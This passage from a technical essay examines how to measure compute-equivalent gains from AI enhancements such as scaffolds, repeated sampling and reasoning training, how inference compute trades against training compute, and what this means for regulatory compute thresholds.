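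That kind of experiment would not help with many agents. The survey describes one that plays Minecraft and another that plans chemical syntheses and controls the laboratory equipment. A language model alone only produces text, so it scores zero on these tasks however much pretraining it gets. The gain is then undefined, and calling it infinite would be misleading. The model scores zero because it has no way to act, and this may hide large differences in how well models of different sizes would perform if they could act.

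### Multipliers that describe impossible training runs

A large gain may also imply a training run that nobody could carry out. In a 2025 article on reasoning models, Epoch AI noted that the pretraining run implied by a very large multiplier can be "purely fictional", because too little data exists for it. Developers could add synthetic data, but that would probably change how performance grows with compute.

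How much data a run needs follows from the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. With compute C = 6ND, the number of tokens is

D = √(C/0.3),

so a gain of G requires √G times as much data as a compute-optimal run with the original compute. PaLM 8B took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Multiplying that by 1,700 gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP and 15 trillion tokens, which is as much text as Llama's 8-billion-parameter model saw. The 1,700x figure is therefore doubtful as an estimate, but it describes a possible model. Multiplying by 1,200,000 gives 5 × 10^28 FLOP and 400 trillion tokens, about eleven times what the Qwen3 models saw.

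Google trained all three PaLM models on the same 780 billion tokens, so extrapolating their trend means adding parameters but no data. On that trend, the model that matches Minerva 8B with voting would have about 10^16 parameters. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, adding parameters alone cannot reduce error below a limit set by the data, so a model trained on those tokens might not score 25.4% however large it was.

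### What to try, and in what order

The simplest remedy is to report a lower bound, such as "more than 63x" instead of 1,700x for Minerva 8B on MATH. This requires the enhanced system to clearly outperform the larger model, so the original HumanEval result for LATS would not have qualified.

If a bound isn't enough, the analyst can extrapolate and report how far as C'/C_max, where C_max is the compute of the largest plain model in the fit. For Minerva 8B on MATH, this ratio is 27 without voting and about 19,000 with it. Krajewski and colleagues tested their curves on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those they had fitted, which is some evidence that extrapolation works over that distance. Beyond a factor of ten or so, it is better to give only the bound.

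For agents, the next option is to put every model in the same simple scaffold and measure the gain over that scaffold. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agent designs this way but had little data. Suppose that with a simple scaffold, models score 20% at 10^24 FLOP and 35% at 10^25, and that a better scaffold raises the smaller model to 29%. The gain over the simple scaffold is 10^(9/15), or about 4x. The report needs to name the simple scaffold, because this figure doesn't measure the gain over a bare model.

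Recent studies have run several scaffolds on several models, as this requires. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared ReAct with two more structured scaffolds on five models, using questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap was 28 points without the runs affected by a software fault. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. A gain measured on one model may therefore not hold for a larger one. Part of the gap between scaffolds may come from their tools, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two had a search tool.

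The choice of simple scaffold also affects the result. *AI Agents That Matter* found no significant difference on HumanEval between the best complex agents and retrying with increasingly random output, so the simple scaffold should at least allow such retries. ReAct may be too weak a standard. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), it was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Switching from ReAct to another scaffold raised GPT-4o's score from 40% to 67%, though on only 15 tasks. In the same test, adding solved examples tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. If a gap like this were used as the baseline's slope, tripling it would reduce a gain of 1,000x to 10x.

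On some benchmarks, changing the scaffold also changes the order of the models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine agent benchmarks. They estimated how well a ranking of models under one scaffold carries over to another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, with wide uncertainty because each benchmark had just two or three scaffolds. Where agreement is that low, scores might rise with compute under one scaffold and fall under another. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. Hardy and colleagues recommend testing the same models under several scaffolds, and a gain over a simple scaffold needs the same check.

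*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also varies the model and the scaffold separately on a fixed set of tasks to show what each contributes. But calculating a compute-equivalent gain requires knowing each model's training compute, which developers rarely disclose for commercial models. An open-weight family with several sizes and known token counts would work better.

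Changing the test may help when the baseline is flat or the scores are near the ceiling. If scores are near the ceiling, the analyst can use harder questions. If the baseline is flat near zero, partial credit can reveal progress that a pass-or-fail score misses. WebShop, a simulated online shop, measures both the share of the customer's requirements that the chosen product meets and the share of purchases that meet all of them. With GPT-3.5, LATS raised the first from 53.8 to 75.9 and the second from 28% to 38%. Giving every model part of the solution, as in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, can also raise weak models' scores from near zero. The gain then applies to the new score, and the analyst still has to check that plain models' results on the new score improve with compute.

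If none of this works, the analyst should not report a multiplier. They can instead report the scores with and without the enhancement, the number of tasks and attempts, the feedback the system received, and whether a plain model could have attempted the tasks.

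## Separating the gain from the extra inference compute it costs

Davidson and colleagues list two enhancements with gains of about 10x. One is fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations, as Microsoft did with Orca, which doesn't change the compute needed to answer a question. The other is the LATS agent, which on HumanEval uses about 80 times as much inference compute as asking the model directly. A company with millions of users might adopt the first but not the second. The compute-equivalent gain doesn't distinguish them because it counts only pretraining compute, so a report of a gain should also state how much inference compute the enhancement uses.

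### Defining the exchange rate

The two numbers combine into an exchange rate, the orders of magnitude (OOMs) of inference compute spent for each OOM of training compute saved. If an enhancement has a gain of G and multiplies the model's inference compute per query by k, then

rate = log₁₀k / log₁₀G.

Matching the gain from ten times the pretraining compute takes ten times the inference compute at a rate of 1, and a hundred times at a rate of 2. The last column of this table is calculated from Davidson and colleagues' figures.

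| Enhancement | Gain | Inference compute | OOMs of inference per OOM of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10x | 1x | 0 |
| Better choice among AlphaCode's candidate programs | about 6x | below 2x | below 0.4 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | above 9x | 10x | below 1.05 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | above 26x | 200x | below 1.6 |
| LATS on HumanEval | above 10x | about 80x | below 1.9 |

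The limits in the last column are only as reliable as the gains used to calculate them. In the later rerun of the HumanEval test, LATS had a gain of 1.6x to 2.6x, which would put its rate between 4.6 and 9.

This formula compares the enhanced model with its own plain version. One can also compare it with the larger plain model whose score it matches, which is itself more expensive to run. Under compute-optimal training, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, so a plain model with G times the training compute costs about √G times as much per token. The rate becomes

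log₁₀(k/√G) / log₁₀G = log₁₀k / log₁₀G − 0.5.

For chain-of-thought prompting, this lowers the limit from 1.05 to 0.55. Anyone who publishes an exchange rate should name the model used for comparison, since a difference of half an OOM per OOM adds up quickly.

### Curves of equal performance

The tradeoff between training and inference compute was known before anyone applied it to chatbots. Andy Jones's 2021 experiments tested AlphaZero, a game-playing system that searches through possible moves, on the board game Hex. They showed that a player with less training compute could play equally well by searching more during the game. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites these experiments for its own estimate.

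Villalobos and Atkinson extended the idea to language models in their 2023 report. For each technique, they drew curves of equal performance on a log-log graph of training compute against inference compute. In the middle of a curve, a developer can use more of one kind of compute to reduce the other. Towards the ends, the curve straightens into an L shape, and even a large increase in one kind barely reduces the amount needed of the other. They counted the tradeoff as efficient where reducing either kind by one order of magnitude required increasing the other by less than six, and called the length of that stretch the span.

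Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates. The last column divides the second span by the first.

| Technique | Span in training compute (OOMs) | Span in inference compute (OOMs) | Inference per OOM of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the balance of model size and data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search, as in AlphaZero | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
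| Pruning (removing parameters) | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The fifth technique, chain of thought, has no span because developers usually either use it or don't, with nothing in between.

Only some of these techniques can produce a compute-equivalent gain. Search, sampling and chain of thought can, because they improve a finished model by running it for longer. Overtraining a small model and pruning a large one both use extra training compute to reduce inference compute, and the technique in the first row can't further reduce the training compute of a model that is already compute-optimal.

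Villalobos and Atkinson expected, as a rule of thumb, that each technique would save about 1 OOM of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than 1 OOM of the other. They considered it exceptional for the savings from two techniques to add up in full, though they found some cases. Overtraining and pruning, for example, both reduce the number of parameters, so a developer who has done one gains less from the other. They put the usual limit for combined techniques at 2 to 3 OOMs. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* likewise describes the trade as limited, often to a span of a few OOMs.

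### Generating many answers

Repeated sampling has the longest span in the table when a computer can check the answers cheaply, as with a program that must pass automatic tests or a formal proof. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will find a solution within a thousand attempts 63% of the time. Repeated sampling is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer and wrong attempts do no harm. Villalobos and Atkinson did not expect many economically important tasks to meet both conditions, though they mention hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

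Sampling also stops helping once the only problems left are ones the model can't solve. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of half the problems on a test and can never solve the others. Its average success rate is 10%, from which the formula predicts 99% after 50 attempts. The true figure is 50%, and more attempts will not raise it. Extrapolating from an average score therefore overestimates the gain.

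The main example of large-scale sampling is AlphaCode, which DeepMind built for programming contests. It generates up to a million programs per problem and submits at most ten. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that the share of problems solved rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, and with the logarithm of training compute. The trend for samples bends slightly downwards when the system may submit only ten programs. Each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the number of samples by a constant factor, so costs "quickly become prohibitive".

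Davidson and colleagues estimate that increasing the samples from a thousand to a million gave a gain of more than 100x. They compare AlphaCode models with 300 million and 9 billion parameters, whose training compute differs by a factor of about 100. Using 3 OOMs more samples therefore saves at least 2 OOMs of training compute, a rate of at most 1.5. Each sample from the small model also takes about a thirtieth as much compute, so its million samples take only about 33 times the compute of the large model's thousand. Measured against the large model, the rate is below 0.8. This is better than the 1.45 in the table, perhaps partly because Davidson and colleagues usually keep the pair of models with the highest gain.

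The larger AlphaCode models also improve faster with each tenfold increase in samples. A small model with many samples can outperform a large one with few, but if neither has a sample limit, the large model's lead grows as both take more samples.

### Comparisons at equal total compute

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether a developer with a larger budget should spend it on a bigger model or on more inference with the existing one. On MATH, they compared a version of PaLM 2 that had extra inference compute with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once. The smaller model used the extra compute either to revise its answers repeatedly or to search for a solution using a verifier that scored each step.

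The fair amount of extra inference depends on how much the developer will use the model. Let M be the ratio of the models' sizes, D_pre the number of training tokens, the same for both, and D_inf the number of tokens that the model would ordinarily generate over its lifetime. Training takes 6ND_pre operations and inference takes 2ND_inf. The total is the same for both options if the small model's inference compute is multiplied by

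M + 3·(D_pre/D_inf)·(M − 1).

Snell and colleagues tested three ratios of inference tokens to training tokens. With M = 14, the formula gives these allowances:

| Inference tokens per training token | Inference compute allowed to the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258x |
| 0.79 | 63x |
| 22 | 16x |

The fewer questions a smaller model will answer, the more inference compute it can use on each before its total compute matches the larger model's. Consistent with this, extra inference generally did better on easy and medium questions and where expected use was low. The larger model did better on hard questions or under heavy use, and extra inference helped very little on the hardest questions. Snell and colleagues conclude that pretraining and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

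Several choices in the experiment favour the small model. The larger model got no extra inference, although sampling a few answers and taking a vote would probably have helped it. The researchers sorted questions by difficulty using 2,048 sampled answers to each, chose the best strategy for each level, and did not count the compute used for sorting. They also enlarged the model without adding data, which is a less efficient way to use training compute. The small model's failure on the hardest questions is therefore convincing, but its advantage where it succeeded could shrink against a stronger large model.

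Counting operations also leaves out delay. In the doctoral thesis *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, Snell (2026) points out that a model that thinks for longer keeps the user waiting and repeats much of the same work when it gets several related questions. More pretraining causes less of both problems.

### Exchange rates for recent models

Ruiloba Portilla made the most recent estimate, in August 2026, from public benchmark runs. To score 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens over the whole test, while models trained with about a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. The reported estimate is 1.4 OOMs of inference per OOM of training, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson. But 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, which is 1.16 OOMs. Both figures are in tokens, and a smaller model needs less compute per token. If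 the models were compute-optimal, the smaller ones would need about 0.7 OOMs more inference FLOP than the larger ones.

The study's design creates more uncertainty than the choice between 1.2 and 1.4 does. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into bands by training compute and by tokens used, averaged the ten highest scores in each combination, and read off where the resulting curves crossed 70%. The training-compute bands are half an OOM wide, so models in two bands whose lower edges are 1 OOM apart could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs. That alone allows a rate in tokens from 0.8 to 2.3. Training compute is also an outside estimate for most commercial models.

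A more basic weakness is that the bands contain different models. Newer models tend to score higher and use more tokens, so some of the improvement credited to longer thinking may come from better data or post-training. Taking the ten best scores also favours combinations with many models. The result describes what developers achieved at each level of training and inference, and is weaker evidence of how one model's score would change if it thought for longer.

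A smaller comparison in the same analysis avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and users can set either to think for a short, medium or long time. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute. If a score rises by a points per OOM of training compute and by b points per OOM of inference compute, then removing one OOM of training compute requires adding a/b OOMs of inference compute to keep the score constant. Both slopes can be measured on these two models.

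The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but the value of extra thinking varied widely between tasks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the smaller model gained more. Larger models tended to benefit more on the harder benchmarks. When they do, more thinking widens the gap between small and large models, and an exchange rate from an easier test will overstate what a small model can do on a harder one. Two models with a few settings each are enough to show that the rate varies, but not to establish a typical value.

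*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) measured inference compute in FLOP per question for 19 open models. Accuracy rose with compute, then levelled off below 10^16 FLOP per question on GSM8K and MATH-500 and at considerably more compute on harder tests. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched models above 30 billion by writing longer chains of reasoning, and still used less inference compute in total. This fits the lower of the two exchange rates, which accounts for the smaller model using less compute per token.

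They also found that 97% of the models used more compute on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. Long answers are therefore partly a sign of difficulty, and a plot of scores against tokens can flatten or fall even where extra thinking helps. To measure the exchange rate properly, researchers would have to set the token budget themselves and vary it on the same questions. They should also count the compute used by attention, which grows with the square of the length. The usual rule of two operations per parameter omits this and so underestimates the compute used by very long chains of thought.

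### When training a larger model costs less

An exchange rate becomes a cost only when combined with the number of queries. Suppose that training a plain model takes T FLOP and answering a query takes q. One developer adds an enhancement with a gain of G that multiplies inference compute by k. Another trains a compute-optimal model with G times the compute. After n queries, the totals are

- enhanced model: T + k·q·n
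- larger model: G·T + √G·q·n

and they are equal when

n = (G − 1)·T / [(k − √G)·q].

For GPT-3 answering with a thousand tokens, T is roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP and q is roughly 3 × 10^14 FLOP. Suppose an enhancement has a gain of 10 and makes each answer use 10 times as much compute. The larger model that matches it uses ten times as much compute to train as the original model, and about 3.2 times as much per answer. After about 1.3 billion queries, the larger model has used less compute in total than the enhanced one.

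That number is large for a research group but small for a popular service. Epoch AI quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. At a thousand tokens per query, the company would reach 1.3 billion queries in 13 days.

The result depends heavily on k. If the enhancement multiplied inference compute by 100, the larger model would use less total compute after 93 million queries. If it multiplied inference compute by three or less, the enhanced model would always use less in total, because the larger model needs more compute to run as well as to train. Developers can also apply an enhancement only to the queries that need it. If k is 10 and one query in a hundred needs it, average inference compute rises by 9%, and the enhanced model uses less total compute however many queries there are. But the larger model would improve the other 99 answers too, so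 the two options would no longer perform equally.

When a developer expects heavy use, a smaller model trained on more data is also a better comparison than a compute-optimal one. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 106 small models, with the number of samples per question as a third variable beside model size and data. With training and inference budgets both fixed, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on much more data. On the word-prediction test LAMBADA, the budgets allowed 27 samples from an overtrained model with 37 million parameters, which succeeded 49.9% of the time. They allowed about two samples from the best compute-optimal model, which had 455 million parameters and succeeded 27.3% of the time.

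Roberts and colleagues counted a question as solved if any sample was right, so their comparison assumes a perfect checker. None of their models had more than a billion parameters. Still, the comparison shows that both models in the break-even calculation could use less inference compute. Overtraining the larger model would make the break-even point come earlier, and overtraining the enhanced one would make it come later.

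Epoch AI derives how a developer should split a total compute budget between training and lifetime inference if the two can be traded at a constant exchange rate r, measured between systems that perform equally well. Total compute is lowest when r/(1 + r) of it goes to training and the rest to inference. At r = 1.45, that is 59% and 41%. A company that uses more than 41% of its compute on inference could get the same performance with less total compute by training more. An enhancement that multiplies inference compute may therefore be worthwhile for a lightly used model but not for a heavily used one, even though its compute-equivalent gain is the same for both.

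### The dispute over training-compute thresholds

Someone who wants to misuse a model may need only a few answers. A compute-optimal model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses about 10^11 FLOP per token, or about 10^14 for a thousand-token answer. Using 10,000 times as much compute on one answer takes 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the training compute. The break-even point therefore doesn't matter to that person, and laws that apply only to models above some amount of training compute may not cover the model.

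Toby Ord made this argument in the Forethought essay in February 2025. His rule of thumb is that each OOM of inference is worth 0.7 OOMs of pretraining. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Ord expected inference scaling to "derail" governance by compute thresholds. He is more cautious in the October version, where he argues that inference scaling complicates the thresholds but regulators need not abandon them, because models with more training compute can use extra inference too and will probably remain the most capable.

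Ruiloba Portilla replies that the data do not support a jump from 10^24 to 10^27. Returns to extra tokens diminished in every half-year period examined, scores levelled off, and models with more training compute did better at any given token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds remain useful if they allow for some improvement from inference.

The two sides nearly agree on the exchange rate. Ord's 0.7 is equivalent to the reply's 1.4 OOMs of inference per OOM of training. At that rate, 4 OOMs of inference are worth 2.9 OOMs of training if the rate compares a model with its own plain version, or 2.1 if the rate compares the model with the larger one it matches. They disagree about how far the trade can go before it stops working. Ord's example needs nearly the whole range that Villalobos and Atkinson thought possible for combined techniques, so it is an extreme case for ordinary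 tasks.

The reply is less reassuring for tasks whose answers are easy to check. It covers single runs of a benchmark and, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, leaves out repeated sampling with filtering, which can substitute inference compute for training compute over the widest range. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that 5 to 6 OOMs of extra inference could save 3 to 4 OOMs of training on such tasks, while on other tasks 2 to 3 OOMs of extra inference could save about 2. Finding a working attack on a computer system is plausibly an easily checked task, since the attacker can see whether the attack succeeded.

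The plateaus are also moving. On most benchmarks in the 2026 analysis, the number of tokens used by the best-scoring model grew over time. Ord cites OpenAI's o3, which could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But o3 is a different model with better training, so the comparison does not show that one model can make good use of a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord's second argument concerns inference during training. A developer can let a model think for a long time, train a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go this way. The finished model would be more capable without using extra inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla finds this argument harder to dismiss, because the cost of reaching a given score on one index of benchmarks has fallen by a median of 73x a year, which makes the training data much cheaper to generate. We can't tell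 from public data whether developers are running such a loop successfully. A rule that counts all training compute, including the inference used to generate the data, would at least include the compute such a loop uses.

Thresholds are harder to adjust for inference compute spent after release. For distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* suggests lowering the threshold by the amount of compute saved, for example from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in the European Union. That works because the saving is already built into the model. With inference, the saving depends on how much compute each user later spends, which a regulator can't know when the model is released. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long inference, or capability tests that assume a large inference budget.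 The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute when they assess risks.

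## Estimating the gain from reasoning training in commercial models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Reasoning training teaches an existing language model to write a long chain of thought before it answers, mostly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers rarely publish scores for the same model before and after this training, so outsiders have to estimate the gain from public benchmark results and guesses about how the models were made.

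### Nine times GPT-4o

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from o1's reasoning training for Epoch AI in August 2025. They fitted a sigmoid to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against estimated training compute and found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. They then divided that figure by the compute of GPT-4o, which they assumed was o1's base model. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, the gain was about 9x.

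They repeated the calculation on the hardest MATH problems and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a competition for strong high-school students. They also tried other versions of o1 and its successor o3, always using GPT-4o as the plain model. For Anthropic's models, they treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. The gains ranged from about 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x.

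No other model family was usable. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Gemini had no compute estimates. DeepSeek's plain model, V3, had also learned partly from an earlier version of the reasoning model R1, so using V3 as the baseline would understate the gain from reasoning training.

The three tests suit reasoning models well because their answers are easy to check. About 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had a suitable pair of models showed essentially no improvement. Two weak cases were guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction. The gain on such tasks is about 1x. Benchmarks probably overrepresent tasks that are easy to check.

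### Were the pairs right?

The 9x would be too high if o1 had started from a better model than GPT-4o, because it would then include some improvement in pretraining. Pretraining loss can help check this, since it measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and two models with the same base should have the same loss. In late 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, and in response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported Anthropic's.

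The table combines these losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post. Losses can be compared only within a company, because each company measures them on its own data.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
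| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The guesses look good. The equal losses are consistent with o1 being GPT-4o with more training, and SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. Ho and Berg were least sure about o3, which they thought might have started from GPT-4.1. But o3's loss is so close to GPT-4o's that a better base can explain little of its lead. The estimate would still be wrong if o3's base took a different amount of compute to train than GPT-4o.

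Even with loss matched, some of the seven index points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its predecessor may have come from ordinary post-training rather than reasoning training. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored three points higher than the June version with nearly the same loss, though neither is a reasoning model.

The index can also be used to roughly check the size of the gain. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o1 but a lower score, so reasoning training raised the score by more than the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 did. OpenAI has not disclosed how much that step increased compute. If compute rose by a factor of 5 and the index rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, o1's gain is 5^(15.5/10), or 12x. If compute rose by a factor of 10, the gain is 35x. Both are within Ho and Berg's range. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)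 points out that the index scores come from different test settings, which weakens this check.

### Errors in the curve

An error in the compute estimates matters only if it affects some models more than others. If every GPT model took twice as much compute as Ho and Berg assumed, the curve would move right by a factor of two, the divisor would double, and the gain would stay the same. If only GPT-4o took twice as much, the gain would fall by nearly half.

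With only a few plain models, one unusual score can change the whole curve and make the estimated gain too high or too low. The risk is greatest on Mock AIME, where plain models were improving slowly and reasoning models scored far above them. The estimate there depends on extending a shallow curve, which was also the problem with Minerva's gain on MATH.

Improvements in pretraining also distort the curve. The GPT models came out over several years, and later ones had better data and methods as well as more compute, so scores rise faster with compute than they would if the data and methods had stayed the same. Ho and Berg warn that this could make their estimates of the gain too low, since the steeper curve reaches o1's score with less compute.

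*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the improvement is 44-fold over six years, or about 3.5-fold over two. Suppose OpenAI's compute rose tenfold over two years of progress at that rate. A rise in score that seemed to take 10 times the compute would have taken about 35 times with the recipe and data held fixed, and a measured gain of 9x would become about 30x. The experiments were tiny by commercial standards and used fairly easy tests, so this is only an illustration.

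Ho and Berg's method can also err in the opposite direction, which they do not mention. They divide by GPT-4o's actual compute, and GPT-4o's score affects the result only as one of the points used to fit the curve. If GPT-4o scored above the curve because of its better recipe, the estimated gain from reasoning training includes an advantage that GPT-4o already had. Using the curve to convert both models' scores to compute, as Fang and colleagues did for Llama, would remove this error but not the one from the slope.

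Newer models could make the slope error worse. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. To the extent that better methods caused the change, a curve that includes the 2026 models will be too steep for measuring what reasoning training adds. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the small difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. That supports a large gain from reasoning, though OpenAI's held-out dataset was small and came from its own code.

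### Training or longer thinking

A reasoning model benefits both from its training and from the longer answers it writes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet offers a way to separate the two, because users can turn its extended thinking off. Ho and Berg calculated the gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both modes and divided one by the other:

gain from thinking = gain with thinking on / gain with thinking off.

Both gains have the estimated compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the denominator, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. The gain from thinking therefore doesn't depend on that estimate or on which model Anthropic started from, but the gain from training depends on both.

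The two parts were roughly equal on a logarithmic scale. A total gain of 10x, for instance, would be about 3.2x from training multiplied by about 3.2x from thinking.

But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning it on multiplied that by a further 10 to 20. Epoch AI acknowledges that both the total gain and the split depend on how long the models think.

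Ord used the same data in October 2025 to argue that inference matters much more than an even split suggests. On each benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Ord extended that line back to the number of tokens Claude 3.5 Sonnet used and compared the two models there. Training contributed the difference at that length, and the rest of the improvement came from generating more tokens.

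| Benchmark | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

A straight-line trend cannot hold as scores approach 0% or 100%, and the Mock AIME scores came close enough for this to matter. When Ord used an S-shaped curve instead, he found that longer answers still contributed substantially more.

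These shares are in percentage points, while Ho and Berg's are in orders of magnitude of compute, so the two splits are not directly comparable. The MATH figures do show how much the extra length with thinking off matters. Answers up to 30 times as long added 28 points, or about 19 for each tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the length would add nearly 6 points, about as much as training added at equal length. On this test, roughly half of the gain Ho and Berg attributed to training probably came from longer answers, which would change their even split to something like one quarter training and three quarters thinking.

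Ord's correction to the accounting is right, but it doesn't show that training is unimportant. The 28 points on MATH were available only to a model that had learned to use long chains of thought. To find out how much training matters, one would need a fourth measurement, the score of the model without reasoning training (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) at the same large token budget. If the extra tokens add nothing to its score, training is responsible for all 34 points at that budget. If they add 10, training is responsible for 24. Ord's split shows how much of the improvement a user has to pay for with every answer, so it is the right one for estimating running costs.

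### How long the extra cost lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replies to Ord. It accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. Its main objection is that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly, by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of only about 3 in eight months, equivalent to about 5 in a year.

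Epoch AI also cautions that the measured fall in cost may be larger than the real one, because small models that learn from larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises a later report that found the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

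Only part of this reduces the inference multiplier that should be reported with a compute-equivalent gain. Cheaper chips and faster software lower the cost of a token for plain models too, so a reasoning model that writes 30 times as many tokens still costs 30 times as much to run as a plain model of the same size. The multiplier falls only when models learn to reason in fewer tokens, as happened, for example, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. A report of a gain should therefore give the token counts of the two models it compares, so that forecasters can apply falling prices separately.

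The second disagreement concerns the returns to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement of o1 charted AIME scores against training compute and against inference compute. Scores rose from about 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase in training compute, and from about 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. The unrounded ratio of the two rises implies about 4,300 times, but neither figure is precise because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes. Epoch AI rightly calls this evidence thin. It adds that better algorithms can change the slope substantially, and cites a study in which one method improved more than twice as fast as another.

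### Counting the compute used in post-training

The ordinary gain leaves out the compute spent on the enhancement itself. This hardly mattered for the fine-tuning in the 2023 survey, which typically took less than 1% of the pretraining compute, but reasoning training can take much more.

Let s be post-training compute divided by pretraining compute. The net gain divides by both:

net gain = C'/(C_pre + C_post) = G/(1 + s),

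where C_pre and C_post are the compute the enhanced model used in each stage and G is the ordinary gain, C'/C_pre.

| Post-training as a share of pretraining | Net gain if G = 2 | Net gain if G = 10 | Net gain if G = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 9.9 | 99 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 8.3 | 83 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 5.0 | 50 |

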